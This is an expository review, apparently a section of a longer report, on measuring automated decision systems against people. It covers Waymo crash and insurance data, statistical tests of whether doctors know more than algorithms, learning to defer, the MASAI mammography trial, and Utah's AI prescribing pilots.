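The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 93% fewer with pedestrians, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. A peer-reviewed paper by Kusano and colleagues, which Waymo summarises, found similar reductions at intersections and for pedestrians over 56.7 million miles. Estimates for rarer crashes are imprecise when samples are small. Teoh and colleagues found that the rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than for human drivers, but this was based on three crashes, and the interval ran from 62% lower to 269% higher. Waymo's larger data set has 9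 cyclist injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 65.

### Insurance claims

Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, in a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re covering 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers.

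Claims by other people against a driver mostly cover crashes the driver was responsible for, while Waymo's crash counts include every crash regardless of fault. This could help explain why the reduction in claims is larger. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did human-driven cars, though the interval around that estimate just includes no difference.

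A city that wants fewer injuries should look at all crashes, since a car that brakes unexpectedly could cause injuries without being legally at fault. An insurer setting a premium has more reason to use insurance claims.

### What the data show about deaths

Waymo's 271.3 million miles do not show that its cars cause fewer deaths, even though the total is close to RAND's 275 million. RAND's figure applies only if no deaths occur, and its benchmark covers every kind of American road. Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries and says it has not yet driven enough miles to test deaths separately.

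Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles they studied. Human drivers would be expected to have about 1.1 over the same distance in the same places. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have no fatal crashes over that distance about one time in three.

At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. Waymo lists three crashes that caused a serious injury or death. The data would be significant evidence (at the 5% level) of a lower fatal-crash rate only if no more than one of these was fatal. This calculation is rough because the human rate comes from earlier years and a different mix of cities.

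Waymo has simulated how its software would have handled real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are useful evidence about the kinds of crashes people already have, but they cannot reveal new kinds that only a machine would cause.

### The people who assist driverless cars

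When a Waymo car encounters a confusing situation, it can send a remote worker a request for more information. The crash rates for the machine-only side of the comparison therefore measure the performance of the cars and remote staff together.

The federal crash report form does not distinguish a remote worker who gives advice from one who steers. For driverless trips, Waymo enters "none" as the type of operator, although it uses remote assistance, while Cruise entered "remote". Jang therefore analysed driverless crashes under two definitions. Excluding all crashes marked "remote" left 456, all but one involving Waymo. Including them raised the total to 576.

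Anyone deciding whether to automate driving should consider how much remote workers contribute to safe trips. Waymo reports that an independent audit found its remote assistance in line with industry best practice, but its safety page does not state how many remote workers it employs or how often they assist its cars. If one worker can assist 50 cars, the company has automated most of the work of driving, but if one worker can assist only two, it has moved much of that work to an office. The crash rate might also change if the company added cars faster than staff, or if the connection between cars and workers failed.

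Companies could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the number of requests per thousand miles, the staff hours per vehicle hour and the share of crashes that happened during or just after a request.

### Is the average driver too low a bar?

Streetsblog USA (2026) argues that the average human driver is far too low a bar. That average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. In some of its simulations, Waymo uses a stricter benchmark, an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict develop. Nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so researchers cannot calculate their crash rate.

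To estimate how much the stricter benchmark would matter, suppose impaired and inattentive drivers cover 5% of the miles and have half of the injury crashes. The other drivers would then have injury crashes at about 53% of the average rate, and Waymo's rate would still be about 66% lower than theirs. To match Waymo, these drivers would need a rate 82% below the average. Newer cars do not explain the difference either, since Waymo's insurance claims were 86% and 90% lower than those of human drivers in recent models.

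The average driver is the right benchmark for estimating how many injuries a city would avoid if driverless cars replaced typical driving. If the cars mainly replace taxis, the city should compare them with taxi drivers, but Waymo reports that no suitable public data exist for that group.

Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because they contain nobody who could be hurt. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car. If those crashes had injured people as often as the crashes of occupied cars, the reduction in injury crashes would have been about 66% instead of 75%, counting crashes of unknown severity as injury crashes on both sides. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anybody is inside, and airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes.

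### Can outsiders trust the company's analysis?

Waymo has an interest in the results, but it points out that it uses crash reports that federal law requires, publishes the data behind its comparisons and has put its methods through peer review. Teoh and colleagues' independent study also supports a large reduction in crashes, though it relied on Waymo's mileage figures and the companies' own descriptions of crashes.

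Those descriptions can be misleading. Jang used a language model to classify which vehicle had struck the other based on the descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other, but the model classified it as the striking vehicle in only 7 of them. Jang therefore used the recorded points of contact for the main analysis of rear-end crashes. Human drivers strike another car about as often as another car strikes them, so their ratio of striking to being struck is about 1. For driverless cars, the ratio was 0.121, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.23. This result doesn't depend on mileage or written descriptions, but the companies also supply the contact data.

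Waymo would need to have overstated its mileage more than fivefold for that error alone to erase the 82% reduction in injury crashes.

### Does old mileage count for new software?

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who points out that RAND's calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Waymo breaks this assumption because it pools miles from many software versions and keeps expanding into new areas. Waymo replies that pooling is common in vehicle-safety research, that splitting the miles into smaller groups would make the results less certain, and that recent miles make up a growing share of the total.

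Two of Waymo's data releases show how its crash rates changed. The earlier release covered 170.7 million miles up to December 2025, with 0.71 injury crashes per million miles. The next 100.6 million miles, most of them from the first half of 2026, included about 61 injury crashes, or 0.61 per million. Airbag crashes rose from 0.28 to 0.32 per million miles, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

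Over the additional distance, the number of crashes with a serious injury or death stayed at three, while human drivers would have had about 20 more. With no new crashes of this kind, the rule of three gives an upper bound on their rate of 3 ÷ 100.6, or about 0.03 per million miles, which is about 85% below the human rate. The bound could rise if police reports arrive for cases Waymo has not yet been able to classify.

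Newer software therefore does not seem to have made the cars more dangerous overall, but a single bad update could still go unnoticed. If an update doubled the injury rate for 5 million miles, it would add only about three crashes to the existing 183. Waymo tests each version before release, and passengers depend on those tests to catch such a fault, because it would show up too late in the crash statistics.

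## Testing whether people know something the algorithm does not

Average scores show whether people or an algorithm do better, but not whether the lower scorer could improve the other's decisions. Suppose two patients arrive at an emergency room with the same pulse, blood pressure and test results, but one of them is very pale, and the record has no field for that. An algorithm that uses only the record must give both patients the same risk estimate. A doctor who looks at them can tell them apart, even if the doctor makes more mistakes than the algorithm over a year.

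*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) simulated an expert who forecast less accurately than an algorithm but had information it lacked. The outcome depended on two quantities plus chance. The algorithm received only the first quantity and made the best possible use of it. The expert saw only whether each quantity was positive or negative, and also made random errors. The expert's mean squared error (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome) was 2.67, twice the algorithm's 1.33. But the expert's forecasts contained information about the second quantity, which no algorithm limited to the first could supply. Experts can therefore know something useful even if, as Meehl found, formulas usually match or beat them.

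### Swapping forecasts between identical cases

Alur and colleagues designed a test for this kind of private information. If two cases have identical inputs and the expert knows nothing beyond those inputs, only luck determines which case gets the higher forecast. Exchanging the two forecasts should then be as likely to reduce the expert's errors as to increase them. In statistical terms, the null hypothesis is that the forecast and the outcome are independent once we know the inputs. The test has five steps:

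1. Pair cases whose inputs are as similar as possible, using each case once.
2. Calculate the experts' total error on the paired cases.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, exchange the two forecasts and leave the outcomes where they are. Then recalculate the total error.
4. Repeat step 3 many times, say K = 1,000.
5. Count the shuffled data sets with a smaller error than the real one, and toss a coin to decide whether to count each tie. Call the total J.

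The p-value is (J + 1) ÷ (K + 1). If the real forecasts beat all 1,000 shuffles, the p-value is 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.001. The calculation doesn't use the algorithm's forecasts, so a positive result applies to every algorithm that uses the same inputs.

For example, take 100 pairs of patients whom doctors either admitted or sent home. Swapping the decisions within a pair changes nothing if the doctors made the same decision about both patients or if both had the same outcome. Suppose this leaves six pairs in which the doctors admitted one patient and only one needed care, and they admitted the right patient in five. Choosing by coin toss would beat the doctors by getting all six right 1 time in 64, and would tie with them by getting exactly five right 6 times in 64. Counting half the ties gives a p-value of (1 + 3) ÷ 64, or about 0.06. Counting all the ties gives (1 + 6) ÷ 64, or about 0.11.

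### When the pairs are not identical

The test can go wrong if the inputs within a pair differ. Suppose an analyst pairs a patient aged 50 with one aged 70. A doctor who knows only their ages may correctly rate the older patient as the greater risk. The test would count this as evidence that the doctor has private information, although the algorithm has the ages too.

Alur and colleagues derive a limit on this error. If an analyst rejects the null hypothesis at a threshold of α, the chance of a false positive is at most

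α + 1 − (1 − ε)^L + 1 ÷ (K + 1)

where L is the number of pairs and ε measures the worst mismatch, as the largest amount by which any pair's correct swap probability differs from one half. With α = 0.05, K = 1,000, 100 pairs and an ε of only 0.001, the limit is already about 15%. The actual error rate may be much lower, but analysts usually can't calculate ε because it depends on how the experts make their forecasts.

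In one simulation, the experts had no private information and the 500 cases had three continuous inputs. When the researchers paired all the cases, the test wrongly found expertise in every run. Keeping only the closest pairs reduces this risk but makes real expertise harder to detect.

### Doctors and the Glasgow-Blatchford Score

The researchers applied the test to 3,617 patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding at three American hospitals between 2014 and 2018. They treated admission as a forecast that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or return within 30 days of being sent home. About 42% of patients had one of these outcomes. The table compares the doctors' decisions with simple rules that admit everyone above a given Glasgow-Blatchford Score.

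| Rule | Share admitted | Decisions that were correct | Admitted, among patients with a bad outcome | Sent home, among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The score can easily beat the doctors on overall accuracy, but only by missing more of the patients who need care. A threshold of 7 would send home 27% of those patients, which no hospital would accept. At a threshold of 0, the score catches about as many of them as the doctors do, but the doctors are slightly better at recognising who can go home.

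The test gave strong evidence that the doctors used information outside the score's nine inputs. Among 1,000 pairs with identical inputs, 44 could affect the result, and the doctors chose the right patient in 42 of those. None of the 1,000 shuffles did better. One possible reason is that doctors can ask whether a patient takes blood thinners, which is not one of the score's inputs.

This information may prevent few errors even when the p-value is tiny. Randomly swapping the decisions would have added an average of 40 errors among these 2,000 patients, or two percentage points.

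Some of the advantage may also come from information that would be easy to give an algorithm. The score rounds blood-test results to a few levels, so patients with identical inputs may have had different results. When the researchers used the exact values, the closest 1,000 pairs were very similar but not identical. The doctors chose correctly in 36 of the 42 informative pairs, so rounding seems to explain only a little of the advantage. The pairs could combine patients from different hospitals. If one hospital had sicker patients and admitted more of them, its doctors would appear to have private information that an algorithm could get from the hospital's name.

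### When decisions change outcomes

The test assumes that we know every outcome and that the expert's forecast does not affect it. Admission decisions may violate the second assumption. If doctors admit one of two equally ill patients, that patient may receive treatment and count as having needed care, while the other recovers at home and counts as not having needed it. The doctors would then seem to have chosen well even if they had guessed. Alur and colleagues reply that a different specialist usually decides on treatment, and that they can see when a discharged patient returns. This reduces the problem but does not eliminate it, particularly since they could not see returns to hospitals in other systems.

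Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, adapted the test for college advisers, whose job is to change outcomes. They analysed 424 students at Georgia State University and 20 kinds of help, such as correcting a schedule or suggesting career counselling. Five kinds were associated with students' later grades or enrolment in ways that the matched characteristics did not explain, though all five only narrowly reached statistical significance.

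Such an association could have arisen because the help worked, because the advisers knew which students were in trouble, or because students who planned to return were more likely to ask for a schedule. Schechtman and colleagues prove that data on inputs, actions and outcomes alone cannot establish that advisers used private information to choose help that worked. They therefore also read the advisers' notes, which mentioned topics such as money problems and career goals. But they had matched students on their characteristics at enrolment, so a poor grade from an earlier term could look like private knowledge even though the university had it on file.

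### Groups that no feasible algorithm can separate

Even a significant result does not show which patients benefit from a doctor's judgment. In their 2024 follow-up, Alur and colleagues found 669 different combinations of inputs among 2,893 of the same patients. Most combinations covered only a handful of people, too few to test separately.

They therefore looked for larger groups in which no algorithm from a chosen class could predict much. A group counts as *indistinguishable* if, for every algorithm f in the class,

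|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α within the group

where X is the inputs, Y is the outcome and α is now a small tolerance. The covariance, Cov, measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. In such a group, the algorithms' predictions have almost no relationship with what happens to the patients. If the doctors' decisions do, the doctors add something that the algorithms lack.

The researchers chose decision trees that ask at most three questions in a row, such as whether a patient's pulse is above a certain level. They built a predictor in stages until these trees could barely improve it, then grouped patients by predicted risk, which produced seven groups instead of 669. Among 724 patients set aside for testing, the doctors' decisions still predicted outcomes within groups. In the highest-risk group, the doctors admitted everyone, so their decisions could not help predict outcomes there.

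The method also quantifies the improvement. Within a group, predicting the outcome from the human forecast Ŷ gives a squared error at least 4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α lower than that of any algorithm in the class. Suppose half of a group of 100 patients need care, and doctors admit 50 patients, of whom 35 need it. The covariance is 0.35 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10, so the squared error falls by 0.04 if we ignore α. An algorithm that gives everyone a risk of 50% has an error of 0.25. Predicting 70% for the admitted patients and 30% for the others reduces it to 0.21.

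Across all seven groups, adding the doctors' decisions reduced the squared error only slightly, from 0.144 to 0.136, and the reduction was not statistically significant. The researchers reported a separate confidence interval for each figure, and the two intervals overlap widely. Since both figures come from the same patients, an interval for the difference would have been more informative.

"No feasible algorithm" in this study means no tree with up to three questions. A more complex model might separate patients whom these trees cannot. The 2023 test avoids this limitation because it covers every algorithm that uses the same inputs. The broader definition is still useful to a hospital that can only deploy simple rules, because the hospital can use it to test whether doctors improve on those rules.

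### Useful information without better decisions

*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) applied the same method to 500 chest X-rays, using eight algorithms from a public competition. All eight diagnosed a partly or fully collapsed lung in the same 148 patients. Three radiologists looked at the same images and cleared between 19% and 48% of the patients in this group who did not have the condition.

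The radiologists' judgments were informative, but following them would not have reduced the number of errors much, if at all. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition and 42 did not. One radiologist corrected 18 false alarms but missed 17 real cases. Another corrected 8 and missed 7, and the third corrected 20 and missed 29. For these patients, replacing the algorithms with either of the first two radiologists would have meant one fewer error, and replacing them with the third would have meant nine more.

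The radiologists had only the X-rays, so private information cannot explain what they added. They must have used something in the images that these algorithms, which date from 2021 or earlier, missed. A better algorithm might find it without new data. Habits that radiologists share could also look like knowledge, because the reference standard was the majority opinion of five other radiologists. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem by using blood tests as the standard for another chest X-ray task. They found that radiologists' written reports added information to all five image models they tested, and that the models added information to the reports.

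Information that could improve a decision helps only if somebody uses it well. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that access to an AI's prediction can never make an ideal decision-maker worse, because they give the prediction exactly the right weight and do not double-count information they share with the AI. Real people may give the prediction the wrong weight or double-count shared information. In data on detecting faked videos, Guo and colleagues estimated that the AI's predictions captured about 65% of the available information, while the decisions of people who had seen those predictions captured only 30%.

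### Why the test can miss real expertise

A negative result may only mean that the sample was too small. Alur and colleagues simulated an expert who picked the right case in 70% of pairs. The test detected this expertise about half the time with 20 pairs and about 80% of the time with 40. Every pair in the simulation was informative, but in the hospital data only 44 of 1,000 were. At that rate, a study would need about 900 pairs (1,800 patients) to get 40 informative pairs.

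Rare outcomes and rare decisions make this worse, because most swaps then change nothing. Yes-or-no decisions also leave out information. A doctor may admit two patients but worry much more about one of them, and that pair would not affect the result. Asking doctors to estimate each patient's risk as a percentage would capture the difference.

### Recording what people notice

Information that only people have is a reason to keep them involved until it is recorded in a form an algorithm can use, as when a hospital adds a field for blood thinners or pallor. *A Clustering-Based Machine Learning Approach for Mortality Prediction in Gastrointestinal Bleeding* describes a model that uses 16 inputs to predict death within 30 days. Among 7,166 patients from another health system, the model would assign a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived about 88% of the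 time, compared with 77% for the Glasgow-Blatchford Score. Some of that gain may come from the model's design and narrower target rather than its inputs, since the score also predicts the need for treatment.

Doctors' notes contain many observations that do not fit into a form. *Characterizing the Value of Information in Medical Notes* (2020) found that notes were better than 767 types of structured data at predicting whether patients would return to hospital, but added little to predictions of death. *Improving Hospital Risk Prediction with Knowledge-Augmented Multimodal EHR Modeling* (2025) also found that notes improved predictions of returns to hospital (by about 3.0%) slightly more than predictions of death (by about 2.3%).

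After adding new inputs, a hospital should repeat the test to see whether its doctors still know something more. The test gets harder with each added input. Ten new yes-or-no fields multiply the possible combinations of inputs by 1,024, so fewer patients have an identical match. The hospital may then have to match patients on the algorithm's predicted risk, which tests only whether doctors can improve that particular algorithm.

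Even if doctors no longer add anything to the decision, clinical staff still have to examine patients to fill in the new fields.

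## Dividing cases between people and machines

When people are better at some cases and a machine is better at others, an organisation can divide the cases instead of giving them all to whichever has the higher average score. To do this well, it has to estimate in advance whether a person or the machine is more likely to get each case wrong.

### The allocation rule

A machine should handle a case if its expected cost is lower than a person's:

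p_M × c + r_M < p_H × c + r_H

Here p_M and p_H are the machine's and the person's chances of an error on that case, c is the cost of an error, and r_M and r_H are the costs of having each do the work, including any checking.

Suppose an office has 1,000 cases. On the 800 routine ones, the machine errs 2% of the time and people 4%. On the 200 hard ones, the machine errs 15% of the time and people 8%.

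| Who does the work | Errors on routine cases | Errors on hard cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 32 | 16 | 48 |
| The machine does everything | 16 | 30 | 46 |
| Perfect split | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Split that misroutes 10% of each group | 17.6 | 17.4 | 35 |

A perfect split prevents about a third of the errors, even though the average error rates, 4.8% and 4.6%, are nearly the same. The routing doesn't have to be very accurate. Misrouting another 10% of each group adds three errors, so the split makes fewer errors than the machine alone until the misrouted share reaches about 47%, close to the 50% expected from random routing.

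Running costs can change which cases should go to people. If a person costs $5 per case and the machine 10 cents, using people for 100 hard cases costs $490 more and prevents seven errors. That is worthwhile only if an error costs more than $70. If errors cost less, the machine should handle every case, even though people are better at the hard ones.

### Predicting who will misread an eye photograph

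In real work, cases don't come labeled "routine" or "hard". In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) tried to predict which cases were which for diabetic retinopathy, a disease in which high blood sugar damages the blood vessels of the retina. The task was to decide from a photograph of the retina whether a patient needed to see a specialist. The reference standard was a grade that several doctors had agreed on after discussing the image.

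Individual doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and a neural network about 4%, but the doctors were less likely to be wrong on about 5% of the images.

To find such images without knowing the right answers, the researchers trained two more small networks. One predicted whether doctors would disagree with each other about an image, and the other predicted whether the diagnostic network would disagree with the doctors. Each image's triage score was the difference between the two predictions. The diagnostic network handled the images on which it had the greatest predicted advantage, and doctors handled the rest.

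The researchers also reassigned the time this saved. Their general problem is to choose a set S of cases for the machine, leave the remaining set T to people, and decide how many human readings k each case in T should get:

minimise Σ g(x) over S + Σ f(x, k) over T, with no more than B readings in total

where g(x) is the machine's error on case x and f(x, k) is people's error after k readings. If doctors could originally read each image once, giving half the images to the machine allows two readings of each of the others. With the best division, the error rate fell to about 3.5%, which removes roughly one in eight of the errors that remained under full automation.

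In the office example, if three people read each hard case independently and the majority decided, their error rate would fall from 8% to about 1.8%. The office would make about 20 errors in total, and people would do 600 readings instead of 1,000. The real gain would probably be smaller, because people often make the same mistake on the same case. Shared mistakes are also a problem for the network that predicted disagreement among doctors, because it would treat an image as easy if every doctor misread it in the same way.

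When Raghu and colleagues sorted the images by actual errors instead of predicted ones, the gains were much larger. They suggest that predicting errors better may now improve results more than making the diagnosis slightly more accurate.

Some organisations consider a machine's error worse than a person's, perhaps because it is harder to notice and correct. Raghu and colleagues handle this by multiplying the machine's errors by a factor λ. If we ignore running costs, the machine in the office example should keep the routine cases as long as λ is below 2. They also found that the network made no errors on the 44% of images ranked safest to automate, so a high λ would not be a reason to reassign those images to people. But they measured that 44% knowing where the errors began. A clinic would have to set the boundary in advance and test it on new patients. If 1,000 new images below the boundary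 produced no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

### Learning when to defer

The simplest way to defer is to pass a case to a person when the machine's confidence falls below a threshold. Raghu and colleagues found that even this rule beat both the doctors and full automation, though by a smaller margin than deferral based on their two error predictors.

A confidence threshold ignores how well the person would do. Suppose the machine is 90% sure about one patient, and doctors are wrong about such patients 20% of the time. It is 95% sure about another, and doctors are wrong about such patients only 1% of the time. A threshold of 92% would send the first patient to a doctor and leave the second to the machine, so each patient would go to whichever is more likely to be wrong. Thresholds also work poorly if the machine's stated confidence is unreliable, as it often is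 with neural networks.

In 2018, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed training the machine with the person's errors in view, which they called learning to defer. During training, the system pays for the machine's errors on the cases it keeps and for the person's errors on the cases it passes on:

total loss = Σ [(1 − s) × machine's error + s × person's error]

where s is 1 if the machine defers and 0 if it does not. The machine gains nothing from improving on cases that people will handle anyway, so the training concentrates on the others.

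Mozannar and Sontag turned this idea into an ordinary classification problem in 2020. Their classifier can answer "defer" instead of giving a diagnosis. In training, "defer" counts as a correct answer whenever the person's recorded answer was right. They proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, this leads to the best possible division of cases.

Both methods need training cases that include both a human's answer and the correct one. A hospital's records may contain many such cases, but only for patients whose outcomes it observed, so the selective-labels problem applies here too.

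### When the people or the cases change

A deferral rule learned from one group of people can fail with another. Suppose the experienced staff in the office example leave, and their replacements get 16% of hard cases wrong instead of 8%. The system still sends them all 200 hard cases, so total errors rise from 32 to 48, two more than if the machine did everything.

A change in the cases can do more damage. If a new scanner raises the machine's error rate on routine cases from 2% to 6%, the split produces 64 errors, while people working alone would still make 48. The office may not notice the extra errors, because the machine's confidence scores may stay the same and nobody checks the cases it decides.

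The office can guard against this by having people check a random sample of the automated cases. In a sample of 200, they should find about 4 errors if nothing has changed and about 12 after the change of scanner. The sample has to be drawn at random from the automated cases, because the cases that the machine defers don't show how often it makes errors on the ones it handles alone.

Dividing the cases can also change how people judge them. If the machine handles all the obvious cases, the share of positives among the rest will be different, and people may become more or less ready to raise an alarm. An organisation therefore needs to test people and the machine working together on real cases, as Swedish researchers did for breast-cancer screening.

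### Breast-cancer screening in Sweden

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which mammograms needed the second reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading.

In the screening described in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, about 7% of the total. Radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 and above they could also display marks on suspicious areas after their own reading. Radiologists made every decision about whether to recall a woman for further tests.

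The trial therefore removed only second readings, and only for women with scores of 1 to 9. At least one radiologist read every mammogram.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results. An interval cancer is a cancer doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the numbers of these cancers.

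| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Because every mammogram still needs one reading, this arrangement cannot save much more than half of the work.

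The result for interval cancers is weaker. The researchers had decided in advance that a rate up to 20% higher would be acceptable. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial shows that the rate did not rise by more than the accepted 20%, but it does not establish that the rate fell. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* overstates this result by reporting the 12% reduction as established.

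The AI group had 420 screening and interval cancers in total, and the other group had 355. If there were no real difference between the groups, chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. Some of the additional 65 are probably cancers that standard screening would have found a few years later, and finding them earlier is the purpose of screening. Others may never have caused harm, in which case finding them exposed women to unnecessary treatment and inflated the sensitivity figure. The AI group had no more low-grade in situ cancers (the kind least likely to spread) than the other group, which is reassuring, but only longer follow-up can show how many of the additional cancers would have been harmless.

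The trial had no machine-only arm, but its records show why radiologists still mattered. If the AI had recalled every woman with a score of 10, it would have recalled 3,800 women instead of the 1,110 whom radiologists chose. Even among the roughly 1% of women with the highest scores, radiologists recalled only 39%, although they had been told to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

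Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, went further in replacing readers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% interval 1.00 to 1.09), and AI as the only reader found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04). Two radiologists still discussed the images that the AI flagged before deciding whom to recall. With AI as the only initial reader, no radiologist would look at most women's mammograms.

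MASAI used one AI system, one manufacturer's mammography machines and 16 radiologists, most of them very experienced, in a programme that recalls few women by international standards. A clinic with less experienced radiologists might get a different result from a single reading. The effect also seems to have grown during the trial, from 20% more cancers detected in the first 80,000 women to 29% more in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to use the AI better or come to trust it more, though chance could also explain the difference. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have started to use AI in screening, and those regions could check whether they get similar results.

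### Choosing what to automate from a few measurements

A trial with 100,000 participants can test only one or two ways of dividing the work. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) presents a way to predict the results of many divisions from one modest experiment. The method needs to know how often the AI gives each level of confidence and how often people are right when they see that level.

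Let x be the AI's estimate of the probability that a statement is true. The estimate has to be calibrated, which means that 70% of the statements it rates at 0.7 really are true. If the AI decides alone, it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Let V(x) be the probability that a person who sees x gets the answer right. To maximise accuracy, the system should automate the statement when

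V(x) < max(x, 1 − x)

An ideal decision-maker would never meet this condition, but real people do, because they sometimes overrule a confident AI when they shouldn't.

Suppose an AI is 95% sure about 600 statements and 60% sure about another 400, and its confidence matches its accuracy. People who see its estimates judge 88% of the first group and 72% of the second correctly. The AI alone gets 810 statements right, and people who see its estimates get 816. If the AI handles the first group and those people handle the second, together they get 858 right.

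The researchers measured V in an online fact-checking experiment, then used it to predict the accuracy of five arrangements, which they tested in a second experiment. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the observed accuracy. The best arrangement automated the statements the AI was confident about and gave people the rest. Showing people the AI's estimates for these statements added almost nothing to accuracy.

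This method also allows for the possibility that people's beliefs and effort depend on which cases they receive and what the AI tells them. Agarwal and colleagues fault earlier methods, including those of Raghu and colleagues and of Mozannar and Sontag, for treating people's accuracy on a case as fixed. The new method still assumes that people respond only to the probability they see and not to how the system words or produces it. The researchers found some violations of this assumption, but they were too small to spoil the predictions.

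Because V describes people and not the AI, the researchers could update their results without recruiting anyone. The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024, and in an August 2026 revision the researchers replaced its estimates with those of GPT-5.6 Sol. The most accurate arrangement then gave people a much smaller but still substantial share of the statements, and it was only negligibly more accurate than full automation. Their rule counts accuracy but not wages, and such a small gain would rarely justify paying people to do this task.

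The participants were members of the public who checked statements online, so the values of V would not apply to professional fact-checkers or physicians. A hospital would need to measure its own values of V.

### Loosening review in stages

A regulator may have to decide before anyone has good measurements. Utah starts with a physician checking everything and reduces the checking as evidence accumulates. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments from a short list of creams and gels. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it takes effect. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards, and after that only a weekly sample.

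These numbers are large enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. By the rule of three, if none of the first 100 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. If none of the first 500 does, it could still be as high as 0.6%. That may be acceptable for acne creams, which seldom cause serious harm, but the schedule would be much too short for drugs that can be fatal.

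A fixed number of patients also doesn't guarantee that the AI has done well. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation* describes a stricter scheme for Legion, a company whose AI renews prescriptions. Physicians review the first 250 requests in advance and must agree with the AI on more than 98% of them. They review the next 1,000 afterwards and must agree on more than 99%. Monthly reviews of random samples follow. An AI with a true disagreement rate of 3% would have about a 13% chance of passing the first stage but almost no chance of passing the second.

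Agreement is still an imperfect measure, because a busy physician may approve the AI's proposal without much thought, which raises the agreement rate whether or not the proposal is good. Physicians could instead write their own prescriptions for some patients before seeing the AI's.

Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to shut down another pilot, in which an AI from Doctronic renews prescriptions (Fierce Healthcare, *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*). State officials replied that the AI must pass a case to a physician if it is complex or contains conflicting information, and that patients and pharmacists can always ask for a physician (Utah Department of Commerce, *Medical Board Doctronic Response*, 2026). This deferral rule protects patients only if the AI recognises such cases. Randomly checking the cases it kept is therefore more informative than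 checking those it passed on.

### A points system for choosing how to use AI

Many organisations have no measurements and no regulator to design a trial for them. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) offers them a questionnaire with 18 criteria, including how complex and variable the task is, how high the stakes are, and whether workers enjoy it. An answer that favours automation scores 0 points, one that favours keeping a person involved scores 2, and one that favours extended back-and-forth work between person and AI scores 4. The total is the sum of these scores, each multiplied by a weight from 1 to 3.

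The researchers used this method to score nine tasks from three kinds of scientific work, based on interviews with experts. Photographing museum specimens scored 16, and they judged it suitable for automation. Five tasks scored from 24 to 30, and for these they recommended that AI advise a person who makes the decision. Three scored 35, and for these they recommended that the person and the AI work back and forth. They set the boundaries between these groups after seeing the scores, and nobody tested whether the recommended arrangements worked better than the alternatives.

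The scores also depend on who assigns them. Two researchers rated each task, and they gave opposite answers about 20% of the time.

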